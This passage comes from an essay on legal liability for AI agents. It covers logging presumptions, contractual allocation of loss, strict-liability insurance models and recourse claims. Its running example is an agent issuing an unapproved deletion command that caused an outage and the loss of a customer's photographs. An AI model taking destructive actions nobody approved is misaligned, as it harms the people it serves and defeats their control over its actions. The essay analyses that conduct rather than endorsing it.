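The last row leaves a gap when the vendor never kept a log. The vendor then has no log at its disposal, so the customer may be unable to use the presumption for withheld evidence. If the agent were a high-risk system, the customer could argue that the vendor broke a mandatory rule by not logging. The court would then have to decide whether that rule is meant to prevent this kind of loss, which is debatable.

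The vendor therefore has mixed incentives to keep logs. A log could reveal a defect that the customer could not otherwise prove, but a vendor without one could lose a case because of a presumption that the log might have helped it rebut. Having no log is probably the greater risk for a vendor that believes its agent usually behaves well.

The vendor's liability to the customer stays the same even if a third party, such as the company that lent the agent an administrator's login, helped cause the damage. The vendor can try to recover part of the money from that company afterwards under national law. The log would therefore matter both in the customer's claim and in any later dispute between the two businesses over how much each should pay.

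### Deciding who pays before anything fails

Parties can avoid much of this by agreeing in advance who will bear a loss. The vendor and the company in the billing case could have signed a contract requiring the vendor to pay up to $100,000 for any unapproved deletion by its agent and the company to bear the rest. An insurer could take on either share. A legislature could go further and make vendors strictly liable for whatever their agents delete, with no need to prove a defect.

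Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to find out whether the fault lay in a sensor, a software update or the owner's maintenance.

The best argument for this approach is that it gives the parties easier questions to answer. To apply the invented contract, they need to establish only that the agent issued the command and that nobody approved it, and two fields in a log can show both. They don't have to ask whether the orchestrator should have checked the diagnosis, or run the thousands of replays that a rare failure may require. The choice of who pays also matters. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them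 most cheaply. For agents, that will often be the vendor, which sees failures across many customers and can change the product.

The main objection is that people stop looking for a fault once they know who will pay. If an investigation costs $30,000 and the loss is $10,000, paying for the loss is cheaper than finding out why the agent deleted anything. The same fault may then harm other customers. The company might also become careless with its logins because the vendor pays for the losses, as drivers might if someone else always paid for their crashes. Settlements can also stop the search for a fault. The confidential agreement over the fire engine crash ended that dispute without a public finding on the cause.

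The objection is much weaker when the loss falls on a party that can fix the fault. A vendor that paid for 100 such deletions a year would lose $1 million, so a $30,000 investigation would be well worth the cost. The objection is strongest when the loss falls on customers or their insurers, who each see only a few failures and cannot change the agent. A contract can also restore some of the incentive by making the customer pay the first part of any loss and requiring the vendor to investigate and share its findings even after it has paid.

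The right to claim money back from others also gives companies a reason to trace a fault. The Product Liability Directive generally preserves that right but allows an exception for small software firms. A manufacturer that builds such a firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to seek repayment if the software proves defective. This protects small suppliers from ruinous claims, but the firm best placed to find the bug may then have little financial reason to look for it.

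Assigning liability in advance does not prevent all disputes. A British insurer has to pay only if the car was driving itself, so the recorder remains important, and a vendor could still deny that its agent issued the delete command. Parties can also litigate a limit on liability, as Delta and CrowdStrike did. And a contract binds only those who sign it. It could have divided the cost of the billing outage between the company and the vendor, but it could not have bound the customer who lost the photographs, because the directive does not let a manufacturer limit its liability to an injured person by contract.
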